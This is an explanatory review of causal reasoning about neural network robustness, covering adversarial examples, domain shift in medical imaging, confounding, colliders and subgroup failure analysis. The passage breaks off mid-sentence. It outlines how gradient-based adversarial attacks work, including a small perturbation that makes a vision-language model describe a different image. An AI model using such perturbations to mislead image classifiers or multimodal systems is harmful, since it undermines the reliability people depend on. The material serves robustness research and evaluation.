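# Causal reasoning about neural network robustness: explaining and reducing failure through interventions

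## Perturbations, causal models and interventions

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, and engineers then measure its accuracy on test examples not used in training. High test accuracy is evidence of good performance only on inputs much like the training inputs. Accuracy often drops steeply when someone alters the inputs slightly or gathers them under different conditions. Robustness is how well a network's accuracy holds up under a stated set of such changes.

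Many of the explanations researchers have offered for these failures rest only on correlation. To go beyond correlation, researchers can treat the source of the data, or the network itself, as a system of causes and effects, change one part of it, and see whether the failure follows. This approach, called causal reasoning, has its own vocabulary and notation, most of which is older than the problem of robustness.

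### How accuracy fails

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) evaluated an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. The network classified 94.78% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy averaged 73.46% on copies of those images degraded by blur, fog, noise and similar effects, and fell to 0.0% when an attack program could shift each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, the widely used network ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.52% on clean images, 38.12% on degraded ones, and 0.0% under an attack limited to shifts of 4 steps.

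The zeros come from adversarial examples, which are inputs perturbed on purpose, within a small size limit, to make the network err. A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Here x is the image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation. The most common limit allows no entry of δ to exceed ε in size, with ε = 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 case. A perturbation succeeds as an attack if the network's answer to x + δ differs from y, and robust accuracy is the share of test images on which no permitted δ succeeds.

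Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for thinking about ε in this way. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. Their illustration used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step in the encoding. They added a faint pattern of noise to an image of a panda, and the network classified the result as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints this famous illustration.

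The standard way to find such inputs is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that starts from a random point within ε of the image, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the network's loss (its numerical measure of error), pulls back any value that has moved beyond ε, and repeats. Even a single large step can be enough. In the same paper, a one-step attack with ε = 0.3, a generous limit, reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%. An attack may miss some adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and if the measured value is 0.0%, the true value is also zero.

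Larger and newer systems have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used perturbations of at most 4/255 to make Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, describe a completely different image in 38.2% of cases. Adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns, helps a good deal. The most robust CIFAR-10 network listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack.

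*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes a test built from 15 types of image corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow and compression artefacts, each at five levels of severity. Many of these corruptions are easy to see, whereas a good adversarial perturbation is not. A larger difference is that corruption robustness is average performance over corruptions chosen without regard to the network, while adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy against changes tailored to the particular network and image.

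Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tailored changes to an input affect a network more than random ones. A unit in the network multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If a perturbation moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes push the total the same way, and it shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 and, for illustration, m = 0.01, the total moves by about 0.96. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of similar magnitude they would typically move the total by about 0.02.

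They concluded from this that the largely linear behaviour of neural networks is the primary cause of the vulnerability. Much of the evidence for this causal claim was indirect, since it came from the success of an attack designed on the assumption of linearity. They also reported that radial basis function networks, which are more nonlinear, can be less vulnerable. But these networks differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides linearity, so the comparison does not show which difference matters.

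A domain is a setting, such as a hospital, region or year, from which a dataset is drawn. When the domain changes, nobody has altered the inputs to defeat the network, and no ε limits the change. Camelyon17-WILDS, a much-used example from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), consists of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The task is to detect tumour tissue at the centre of the patch. In the set-up that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes, the training set holds 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and generalisation is tested on 85,054 patches from another hospital. Accuracy is lower at the new hospital. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists differences between the hospitals in patients, tissue preparation, scanners and staining. These all change together when the hospital changes.

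### Causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and from noise by its own equation. A toy model of the slides needs only five variables. The hospital H affects which patients come in, and so whether a patch contains tumour, T. It also affects the staining recipe, and so how dark the stain is, S. Tumour and stain together produce the image I, from which the network computes its output O:

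T ← f(H, N₁)  
S ← g(H, N₂)  
I ← h(T, S, N₃)  
O ← k(I)

The noise terms N₁, N₂ and N₃ stand for everything the model leaves out. The left-pointing arrow means assignment rather than ordinary equality, so changing S alters I, but changing I does not alter S. A causal graph shows the same structure with arrows from causes to their direct effects, here H → T, H → S, T → I, S → I and I → O.

H is a confounder of tumour and stain, a common cause that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. I is a mediator between stain and output, since stain can affect the network's output only through the image. I is also a collider for tumour and stain, meaning a common effect of both. Holding a collider fixed can make its causes correlate even if they are otherwise independent. For example, densely packed tumour cells and a heavy stain both darken a patch. Among equally dark patches, those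 with a heavy stain are therefore less likely to contain a tumour, even in a hospital where stain and tumour are independent.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the toy model, do(S = dark) replaces the equation for S with the value "dark" and leaves every other equation unchanged, which removes the arrow from H to S in the graph. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines an intervention more broadly as any change to one or more of the assignments, with each such change creating a new domain. Under this definition, moving to a new hospital is also an intervention, although nobody controls it and it alters several equations at once.

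The same work has an example small enough to calculate by hand:

X₁ ← N₁  
Y ← X₁ + N₂  
X₂ ← Y + N₃

Suppose Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂, so that X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it, and let X₁, N_Y and N₂ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Among cases where X₂ happens to equal 3, Y averages 2, because a high X₂ is evidence of a high Y. Under do(X₂ = 3), Y averages 0, because setting an effect does not change its cause. Y averages 3 whether X₁ = 3 is observed or set. If the standard deviation of N₂ is 10 in a new domain, the best prediction of Y from X₂ alone falls from two-thirds of X₂ to about a fiftieth of it, while the best prediction from X₁ alone stays the same.

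### Seeing and doing

P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X was observed to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x in every case. The two can differ, for example, when the causal direction is reversed, as with X₂, or when there is confounding.

Invented numbers show how confounding works. Suppose that half the patches come from hospital A, where 90% have a dark stain and 80% contain tumour, and half from hospital B, where 10% have a dark stain and 20% contain tumour. Within each hospital stain and tumour are independent. A dark patch has a 90% chance of coming from A, so

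P(tumour | dark) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

For a pale patch, the same calculation gives 0.26. A network that labelled every dark patch "tumour" would therefore be right about three times in four on data from these two hospitals. But staining does not cause tumours, so if a laboratory stained every patch dark, half of them would still contain tumour.

The adjustment formula recovers this answer without the experiment, from observed data alone:

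P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) P(c), summed over every value c of the confounder.

With c as the hospital, the adjustment formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The ordinary conditional probability is the same sum, but with each hospital weighted by P(c | x), its share of the dark patches, instead of P(c), its share of all patches. The causal effect of an intervention is the difference in an outcome between two settings of the variable. Here the effect of stain on tumour is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the observed difference is 0.48. That difference is a spurious correlation, meaning an association with the label that does not come from what defines the label and can vanish when conditions change. In a third hospital that stains everything dark, for example, stain would not help predict tumour.

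The formula holds only if the variables in c account for every common cause of X and Y. Adjusting for a mediator would remove part of the effect being measured, and adjusting for a collider would add a non-causal association. Each combination of x and c must also occur in the data. If hospital A stained every slide dark and hospital B stained every slide pale, there would be no pale slides from A, and reweighting could not separate the effect of the stain from that of the scanner, the patients or anything else that differs between the hospitals.

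### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions of this kind on three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns how observing X changes one's belief about Y. For a network, one such question is whether misclassified images are blurrier than the rest. The next level is intervention, which includes questions such as how far accuracy falls if someone blurs the images.

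Counterfactuals are at the top, and concern what would have happened in an observed case had something been different. An example is whether a network that misclassified a blurred photograph would have classified it correctly had the photograph been sharp. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) writes such a quantity as P(Yₓ | X = x′), the distribution of Y under do(X = x) among the units whose observed value of X was x′. To compute a counterfactual from a causal model, an analyst infers the noise terms from what was observed, replaces the equation for X, and runs the model again with the same noise.

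Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues formalised this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proving that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined. In the invented hospital example, records that omitted the hospital would fit equally well with a world in which dark stain causes tumours, and more such records would not settle the matter. Knowledge of how stains work rules that world out. The adjustment formula is consistent with the theorem because it uses the causal graph as well as the data. *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of the field's main frameworks, makes the general point that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis.

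### The world and the network

Work on robustness applies causal models to two quite different systems: the process in the world that produces images, texts and labels, and the trained network. The literature does not always distinguish between them.

Data about the world are plentiful, so associations are easy to estimate. Causal effects are harder to estimate because the equations are unknown, some common causes are unrecorded, and many interventions are slow, costly or unethical. For example, a laboratory can stain two neighbouring slices of the same tissue with different recipes, but it cannot give a patient a tumour to see how the slide changes. The direction of a causal arrow may also be uncertain. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, sorts language tasks into causal ones, where the input causes the label or was collected before it, and anticausal ones, where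 the label comes first. Some tasks are mixed. Classifying tumour slides could fit either category, because the tumour is a cause of the image, but the label in the dataset is an annotation that a pathologist made by looking at that image.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) represents a small trained network as a structural causal model in which the input determines the first layer's values, these determine the second layer's, and these determine the output. The program specifies every equation, and no noise remains once the input is fixed. A researcher can set any unit to zero, replace the computation of a whole group of units, or copy an internal value from one run into another (activation patching). Computing a counterfactual takes one more run of the program. Researchers can therefore answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals),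 which is almost never possible in medicine or economics.

Networks can still be hard to explain. Exact robust accuracy depends on all permitted perturbations, and Croce and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, no known method can compute it for large networks. The units also aren't labelled with the concepts they represent. An explanation in terms of edges, fur or grammar is a simplified causal model of the network, and someone has to propose it and specify which units correspond to which concept.

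Asiaee adds that the result of such a test depends on which interventions the researcher samples and how many. Swapping each variable of the simpler model between two runs with probability 0.1 tests whether that model matches the network under mild disturbance. Raising the probability to 0.5 tests the match under severe disturbance, so the score can change even though the network has not.

A researcher who recolours a digital slide and feeds it to the network can measure exactly how the recolouring affects the output. Whether the recoloured slide resembles what another laboratory's stain would have produced is a separate claim about the world, and it can be false. Jin's method for testing language models on arithmetic problems starts with a causal graph that specifies which factors should affect the answer, such as the numbers and the operation, and which should not, such as incidental wording.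 The experiment then measures how much each factor affects the model's output. On this view, a failure of robustness is a mismatch between a factor's effect on the correct answer and its effect on the model's output. For example, stain has no effect on whether tissue is cancerous, so a network whose answer depends on stain will make errors wherever stain and tumour are no longer correlated.

### One failure, two explanations

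Suppose a tumour detector loses accuracy at a new hospital. A correlational explanation would be that the new slides differ in colour from the training slides, and that the detector errs most often on the patches whose colour differs most. Both statements could be true and useful for predicting where the next errors will fall, but they would be equally true if the scanner or the way technicians prepared the tissue caused the errors and colour merely varied along with it.

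An interventional explanation requires changing the stain and leaving the rest of the image alone. The researcher recolours the misclassified patches to match the training hospitals and counts how many the detector now gets right. The researcher then does the reverse, giving correctly classified patches from a training hospital the new hospital's colours. If accuracy recovers in the first test and collapses in the second, stain is a cause of the errors, and the size of the two changes shows how much of the loss it accounts for. The researcher also makes an edit of similar size that leaves the colours alone, to check whether any edit would have changed the answers.

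Researchers can also intervene on the training data. According to *WILDS*, earlier work had identified staining as the main source of variation between these hospitals, and specialised stain augmentation, which varies the stain colours of the training images, can close the accuracy gap on a variant of the dataset. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the gap closed after an intervention. However, augmentation also makes the training set more varied in general. To attribute the improvement to stain in particular, one would need to show that a second network, trained with equally heavy augmentation of some property other than colour, still fails at the new hospital.

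## Observation: what correlates with failure, and what that leaves undecided

Most analyses of failure start with observation, which takes less effort than recolouring slides or retraining networks. An analyst runs the network on a labelled test set, marks the wrong answers, and looks for properties they share. The analyst changes neither the images nor the network, so the results belong to the lowest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, association.

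### Error rates by subgroup

The simplest way to find what correlates with failure is to divide the test set by a recorded property and compute the error rate in each part. Many examples come from medical imaging, because hospitals record age and sex and mistakes there are serious. Medical studies often report AUROC instead of an error rate. AUROC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and notes that 65.6% of the collection is male.

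Breaking results down can reveal failures that an average conceals. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five models that take both images and text on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy, at 69.8%, while Lingshu had 62.0%. But on the 432 images that showed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung), MedGemma detected 38% of cases and Lingshu 67%. Two other models detected none, but their overall accuracy was only 52% and 53% on a test where guessing earns 50%, so their weakness was already partly visible in the average.

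Kale and Bajwa drew 72 images for every combination of sex, age band, finding and correct answer, so a gap between men and women in their data cannot be due to one sex having more of the difficult findings. This balancing removes only differences in the properties they balanced.

Chance also produces a gap between the best and worst group, even if the network treats all groups alike, and several images of one patient are not independent evidence. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining difference between the groups was due to chance. When they used a test that treated images as independent, the difference in false positive rates was still significant 52% of the time. When they resampled whole patients, the figure was 5.2%, close to the expected 5%.

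### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Subgroup analysis can find only what someone recorded. Slice discovery methods group similar images automatically and then look for groups, or slices, with unusually high error. In the usual definition, which *GH-ESD* (2025) sets out, a group S is an error slice if

E[loss | S] − E[loss] > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the analyst picks in advance.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) clustered images using compressed features from a separate pretrained model and the predictions of the network under study. To check the method, they planted two artefacts in chest X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, and made both correlate with disease in the training data. They treated the lines as annotated and the tag as hidden. Comparing images with and without lines missed the much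 larger performance gap that the tag produced. Clustering found that gap without using either annotation. On photographs of skin lesions with no planted artefacts, the method found a group of 738 images on which the classifier's accuracy was 5%.

Their later study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), applied the approach to a network that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 discovered groups, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded properties such as age, race and type of view. This comparison makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it is, because its clusters depend partly on the network's own predictions. The worst group consisted of images that the network almost always called positive. Sensitivity there was 0.98 and specificity 0.02, so the accuracy of 0.61 mostly reflects the share of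 those patients who really had an enlarged heart. Other groups have no known explanation, including two that were both marked mainly by medical devices in the image but differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

Text classifiers have similar weak spots. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for finding them in toxicity classification. A person says whether selected examples belong to a suspected slice, and the algorithm uses those answers to find the rest of the slice.

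Regression replaces groups with a formula that relates error to several properties at once, including ones that vary by degree. *GH-ESD* does part of this by tracking how error changes as an image fits a proposed description more strongly. A property can also come from text that accompanies the image. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses language-model representations to estimate how probable a finding was before the X-ray. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, X-ray models separated sick from healthy patients less well when doctors had more reason to suspect the disease, with an AUROC of 0.831 in the quarter of cases with the lowest prior probability and 0.738 in the quarter with the highest.

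### Day, night and blur

An invented example shows what such tables and regressions leave undecided. A network classifies photographs of passing vehicles. Its test set has 500 images taken by day, of which 50 are blurred, and 500 taken at night, of which 400 are blurred. The network misclassifies 30% of blurred images and 10% of sharp ones, both by day and at night.

| | Day: errors | Night: errors |
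|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 15 of 50 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Sharp | 45 of 450 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All | 60 of 500 (12%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

Overall, the error rate is 14 points higher at night, but the gap is zero within both the blurred and the sharp images. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls this pattern Yule's association paradox, in which an association appears in the aggregate but in none of the groups. It is a special case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups changes or reverses a relationship.

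Regression reproduces both answers. Let N be 1 for a night image and 0 for a day image, and let B be 1 for a blurred image and 0 for a sharp one. Then

error rate = 0.12 + 0.14 N  
error rate = 0.10 + 0.20 B + 0 × N

Both equations fit the table exactly. The coefficient of N is 14 points in one and zero in the other, and the data do not determine which value is the effect of darkness.

Suppose there is one camera, and it keeps its shutter open longer in the dark, so moving vehicles blur. The causal graph is darkness → blur → error, with blur as a mediator. Darkness raises the share of blurred images from 10% to 80%, and blur raises the error rate by 20 percentage points. The total effect of darkness is therefore 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, all of it through blur.

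Now suppose instead that there are two cameras with fixed shutter times. The staff use an old one on the night shift and a new one on the day shift. The old camera blurs 80% of its images in any light and the new one 10%. The shift is then a confounder, because it determines both how dark the scene is and which camera takes the picture. Darkness itself has no effect on the errors. Here it is right to adjust for blur, which lies on the path from the shift to the errors and does not depend on darkness. In the whole test set 45% of images are blurred, so the adjustment formula gives

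0.30 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.19

for night and the same for day, a difference of zero. With a single camera, where blur is a mediator, the formula would give the same zero and miss the total effect of 14 points.

The right remedy depends on what causes the blur. If long exposure causes it, floodlights as bright as day would cut the night errors from 130 to 60, while a new camera that needs the same exposure would change nothing. If the old camera causes it, floodlights would change nothing and a new camera would cut the errors to 60. Training the network on blurred images could help in both cases, provided that blur itself causes the errors. The table does not establish that either, because blurred vehicles might also be the fastest and the farthest away, and hard to recognise for that reason.

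More images from the same cameras on the same shifts would not settle the question. If the staff had sometimes used the new camera at night, comparing its day and night images could help. An experiment that switched floodlights on for randomly chosen nights could also help.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) propose a general version of such adjustments. An analyst reweights the whole test population so that some property has the same distribution as in one subgroup, then compares the reweighted error rate with the subgroup's. In the example, reweighting all 1,000 images until 80% are blurred gives an error rate of 26%, the same as at night. Blur accounts for the gap statistically whether there is one camera or two. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing the property from knowledge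 of how the data arose. They also prove that in simple, typical cases even the best possible predictor has unequal average performance across subgroups, because the subgroups contain different mixtures of cases, so a gap alone does not prove that the network is defective.

### The same question in 117 X-ray classifiers

Lotfinia and colleagues ran into both kinds of difficulty in real data. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each pairing of nine public image encoders with 13 findings, and compared their AUROC across patient groups. The difference between race groups was significant in 40 classifiers when all patients were pooled, but in none when either of the two hospitals that recorded race was analyzed separately. The hospitals had different proportions of each race group, and every Hispanic or Latino patient in the test set came from the same hospital, so a difference between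 hospitals could appear as a difference between race groups.

The sizes of the gaps make this less clear-cut. The median gap was 0.059 for the pooled patients, 0.034 in one hospital and 0.060 in the other, so the typical gap did not shrink in the second hospital. Because that hospital had fewer patients than the pooled data, a gap there had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance.

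Insurance is a better case for confounding. The AUROC gap between insurance groups was significant in 65 classifiers overall and in 59 when patients were compared within hospitals, but in none when they were compared within both hospitals and age bands. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the X-rays in the group covered by Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, and 28% in the group covered by Medicaid, which is mainly for people on low incomes. Age affects both a patient's insurance and the appearance of the chest, while insurance cannot change a patient's age. This is a reason to adjust for age that does not come from the table. However, the finer division left small groups, so a gap had to reach about 0.107 to be significant.

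The one difference that remained was in the false positive rate, which differed significantly between race groups within one hospital in 107 of the 117 classifiers, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the decision threshold, the score above which a classifier reports disease, before retraining anything. They did not test whether changing the threshold would help.

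### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

The best-known case of a hidden subgroup concerns the treatment for pneumothorax. Doctors often insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set, including those the network had got right, by whether a drain was visible.

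AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without. The overall AUROC, 0.87, looked respectable because 80% of the cases had drains. The lower performance without a drain is a serious failure in practice, since patients with drains are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Simple clustering pointed to the same property without using the drain labels. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in a cluster with many errors and 84% of cases in a cluster with few.

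Newer models show the pattern too, though not always as strongly. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained to match images with text, and all six did worse on images without drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal values of one of the six, MedCLIP, and found an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Even that gap may come partly from wrong labels. An algorithm had supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected. If drains raise the classifier's score, such images make the group without drains look harder to classify than it is.

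The networks may have done worse on patients without a drain because they learned to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung, in which case the drain acts as a spurious correlation. The size of the pneumothorax could also explain the difference, because doctors often leave a small one to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see. Even a network that ignored drains could therefore do worse on patients without one. To fix a reliance on drains, engineers would have to break the link between drain and label in training. If size is the problem, they would need more examples of small pneumothoraces or sharper images.

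*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that favours the drain as the explanation. The networks in the study gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even among patients who had no pneumothorax, so lesion size cannot explain that difference. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because patients with drains may also differ from others in other visible ways. An experiment that erased the drain and left the lung unchanged would be a more direct test.

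Olesen and colleagues then asked why such networks perform differently for men and women. Earlier work had found gaps of this kind even with equal numbers of each sex in training, which suggests that a shortage of female patients does not fully explain them. In CheXpert, drains appeared in 23.0% of the annotated images of men without pneumothorax and 14.7% of those of women. The difference in AUROC between the sexes was significant on an ordinary test set (p < 0.001) but not on one with equal shares of drains (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains cause much of the gap. However, they only adjusted which images entered the comparison, and did not change the images or the network. Equalising drains also tends to equalise whatever accompanies drains, such as other illnesses, which they acknowledge as a possible explanation.

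### Looking only at the failures

If the radiologist had looked only at the missed cases, the link between drains and failure would have remained an impression. Even if most failures lack a drain, that means little without knowing how many successes also lack one. Studying failures alone can also make independent causes of error look correlated, because an error is a collider, a common effect of everything that can cause it.

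Take 1,000 images in which 20% are blurred and, independently, 20% show an object partly hidden behind something else. Let the error rate be 5% with neither problem, 50% with one and 75% with both. The expected failures are then:

| | Object hidden | Object in full view |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 30 of 40 | 80 of 160 |
| Sharp | 80 of 160 | 32 of 640 |

Across all images, the object is equally likely to be hidden in blurred and sharp images. Among the 222 failures, however, it is hidden in 30 of the 110 blurred images (27%) and 80 of the 112 sharp ones (71%). This difference arises because blur can account for a failure, which makes a second cause less likely. An analyst who saw only the failures might wrongly conclude that whatever blurs the images also keeps objects in full view. Blur and hiding stay independent among failures only if the error rate is the product of one factor for blur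 and one for hiding.

Selecting cases by a network's predictions has similar dangers. Kale and Bajwa measured how often a model's answer changed when they replaced an X-ray with one that had the opposite label. To avoid selection bias, they calculated this rate over images that truly showed the finding rather than those where the model had answered "yes".

The test set can itself be a selected sample. For example, a hospital archive may hold images only of patients whom a doctor thought worth examining. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends on both the disease and either the patient's features or subgroup, a predictor that is optimal on the selected data may not be optimal in the full population. An analyst cannot detect this from the archive alone, and has to make assumptions about how patients were selected to correct for it.

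### What correlation is good for

None of this matters much for predicting where the next errors will fall. In the vehicle example, having a person check all 450 blurred images would catch 135 of the 190 errors. This works equally well whether long exposure or an old camera causes the blur. Checking night images instead would work almost as well until someone installed floodlights or changed the shifts.

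Such predictions may not need labels. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered X-rays by the shape of their frequency profiles, which describe how an image's signal divides between coarse structure and fine detail. They trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on pooled images from CheXpert and three other collections. AUROC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much. A hospital could use these profiles to flag doubtful images before anyone knows the diagnosis.

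The direction of the relationship was less consistent. AUROC was lower on images with very unusual profiles than on the rest for several diseases and collections, but higher for two diseases in the Spanish collection PadChest. A warning rule fitted at one hospital could therefore flag the wrong images at another.

Researchers can also use correlations to decide what to test. When Olesen and colleagues looked through the groups of images on which their atelectasis network did best and worst, they noticed heart monitor cables. They labelled 400 images to check. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images from the worst group and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with atelectasis the pattern reversed, with cables in 50% of the images from the worst group and 99% of those from the best. One would expect this pattern from a network that treats cables as a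 sign of disease. Nobody had previously reported cables as a possible cause of failure.

The method cannot be used when there are no failures to sort. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, built images of three handwritten digits in which large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish. One digit selected one of the other two, and the correct label depended on whether that digit was large. Networks trained on as many as 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers recoloured or replaced a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the correct, shape-based label 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour.

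An accompanying theorem shows why more data would not have exposed the problem. If two models fit the observations perfectly but disagree at some rate under intervention, then for any method of choosing a model from observations alone, there is a possible truth, consistent with all the observations, for which the expected error under intervention is at least half that rate. This bound stays above zero at any sample size if the sample never includes the combinations that would distinguish the models. When Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random colour, those combinations did occur, and with enough training images the error on edited digits fell to 3%.

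## Theory: causal graphs of how perturbed inputs arise

Khanzadeh and colleagues knew that colour had no bearing on the correct answer in their digit puzzles, because they had written the rule that produced the labels. Nobody has such a rule for photographs. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) note in *CausalAdv* that algorithms that learn causal graphs from data are of little help, because they are hard to apply to data as high-dimensional as images. Theorists therefore draw the graph by hand, using general knowledge of where images and labels come from, and try to derive from it why networks fail. Three such graphs appeared in 2020 and 2021, and they differ even on whether the label is a cause of the image.

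### Causes that an attacker can change

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide the causes of an image X into three groups. Y is the label, such as the digit that someone meant to write. M contains the causes that a person could alter artificially, such as the digit's position or rotation. Z contains all other causes, such as the writer's personal style, and they assume an attacker cannot change these. The causal graph has the arrows Y → X, Z → X and M → X. The toy model of tumour slides had a similar structure, with the tumour as Y and the stain as M.

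They define a valid perturbation as an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged. An intervention on Y does not count because it would change the correct answer. They also assume modularity, meaning that the mechanism that turns Y, Z and M into an image stays the same whatever value an intervention gives M.

It follows that a network trained on ordinary images can fail on perturbed ones. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction from an image is

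P(y | x) ∝ P(y) Σ P(z) P(m) P(x | y, z, m), summed over z and m,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Modularity keeps the last factor fixed, but an intervention replaces P(m), and the best prediction changes with it. Suppose that all training images are centred, and that digit A has a vertical stroke in column 10 and digit B has one in column 14. A network can get every training image right by checking which column contains ink. If someone shifts an A four columns to the right, the network answers B. Zhang, Zhang and Li report failures of this kind on shifted handwritten digits, and found that training on shifts in one direction made a network worse at handling shifts in the other.

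The network fails because M had the same value in every training image, so it had no data on how M affects X. To succeed, it would have to work out the shift as well as the digit. The failure does not come from a spurious correlation, since M was constant in training and could not correlate with anything.

The derivation is sound for shifts and rotations, but adversarial noise fits it less well. Zhang, Zhang and Li first describe existing attacks as a special kind of intervention on M, but later warn that attacks that follow the network's gradient may not be valid, because they use Y to choose the perturbation and could change the true label. This warning is odd given their graph, where Y is a cause of X, since changing an effect does not change its cause. It makes sense only if the correct label depends on what the finished image looks like. For example, turning a 6 upside down is an intervention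 on M that does not change which digit the writer intended, but any reader will now see a 9. The definition therefore needs a limit on how much M may change, and people have to set that limit by looking at the resulting images.

A more generous reading of the definition would let M depend on Y, provided the changes stay small. The definition would then cover adversarial noise, but Zhang, Zhang and Li's model would be wrong for adversarial images, because it multiplies P(m) by P(y) and so assumes that M and Y are independent.

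### Content, style and the rule behind the noise

*Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality* (CausalAdv, ICLR 2022) has a graph that suits adversarial noise better. Content C is whatever matters for the task, and style S is every other cause of the natural image X. C and S are independent. The arrows are C → X, S → X and C → Y, so the content causes both the image and the label Y, and the label does not cause the image.

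The perturbation E has its own place in the graph, with arrows from X, from Y and from the network's parameters θ, because an attacker with full access uses all three. X and E together make up the perturbed image X̃. Fixing E at zero, a hard intervention, gives natural images. An attack is a soft intervention, which replaces the equation for E instead of fixing its value. The new equation is

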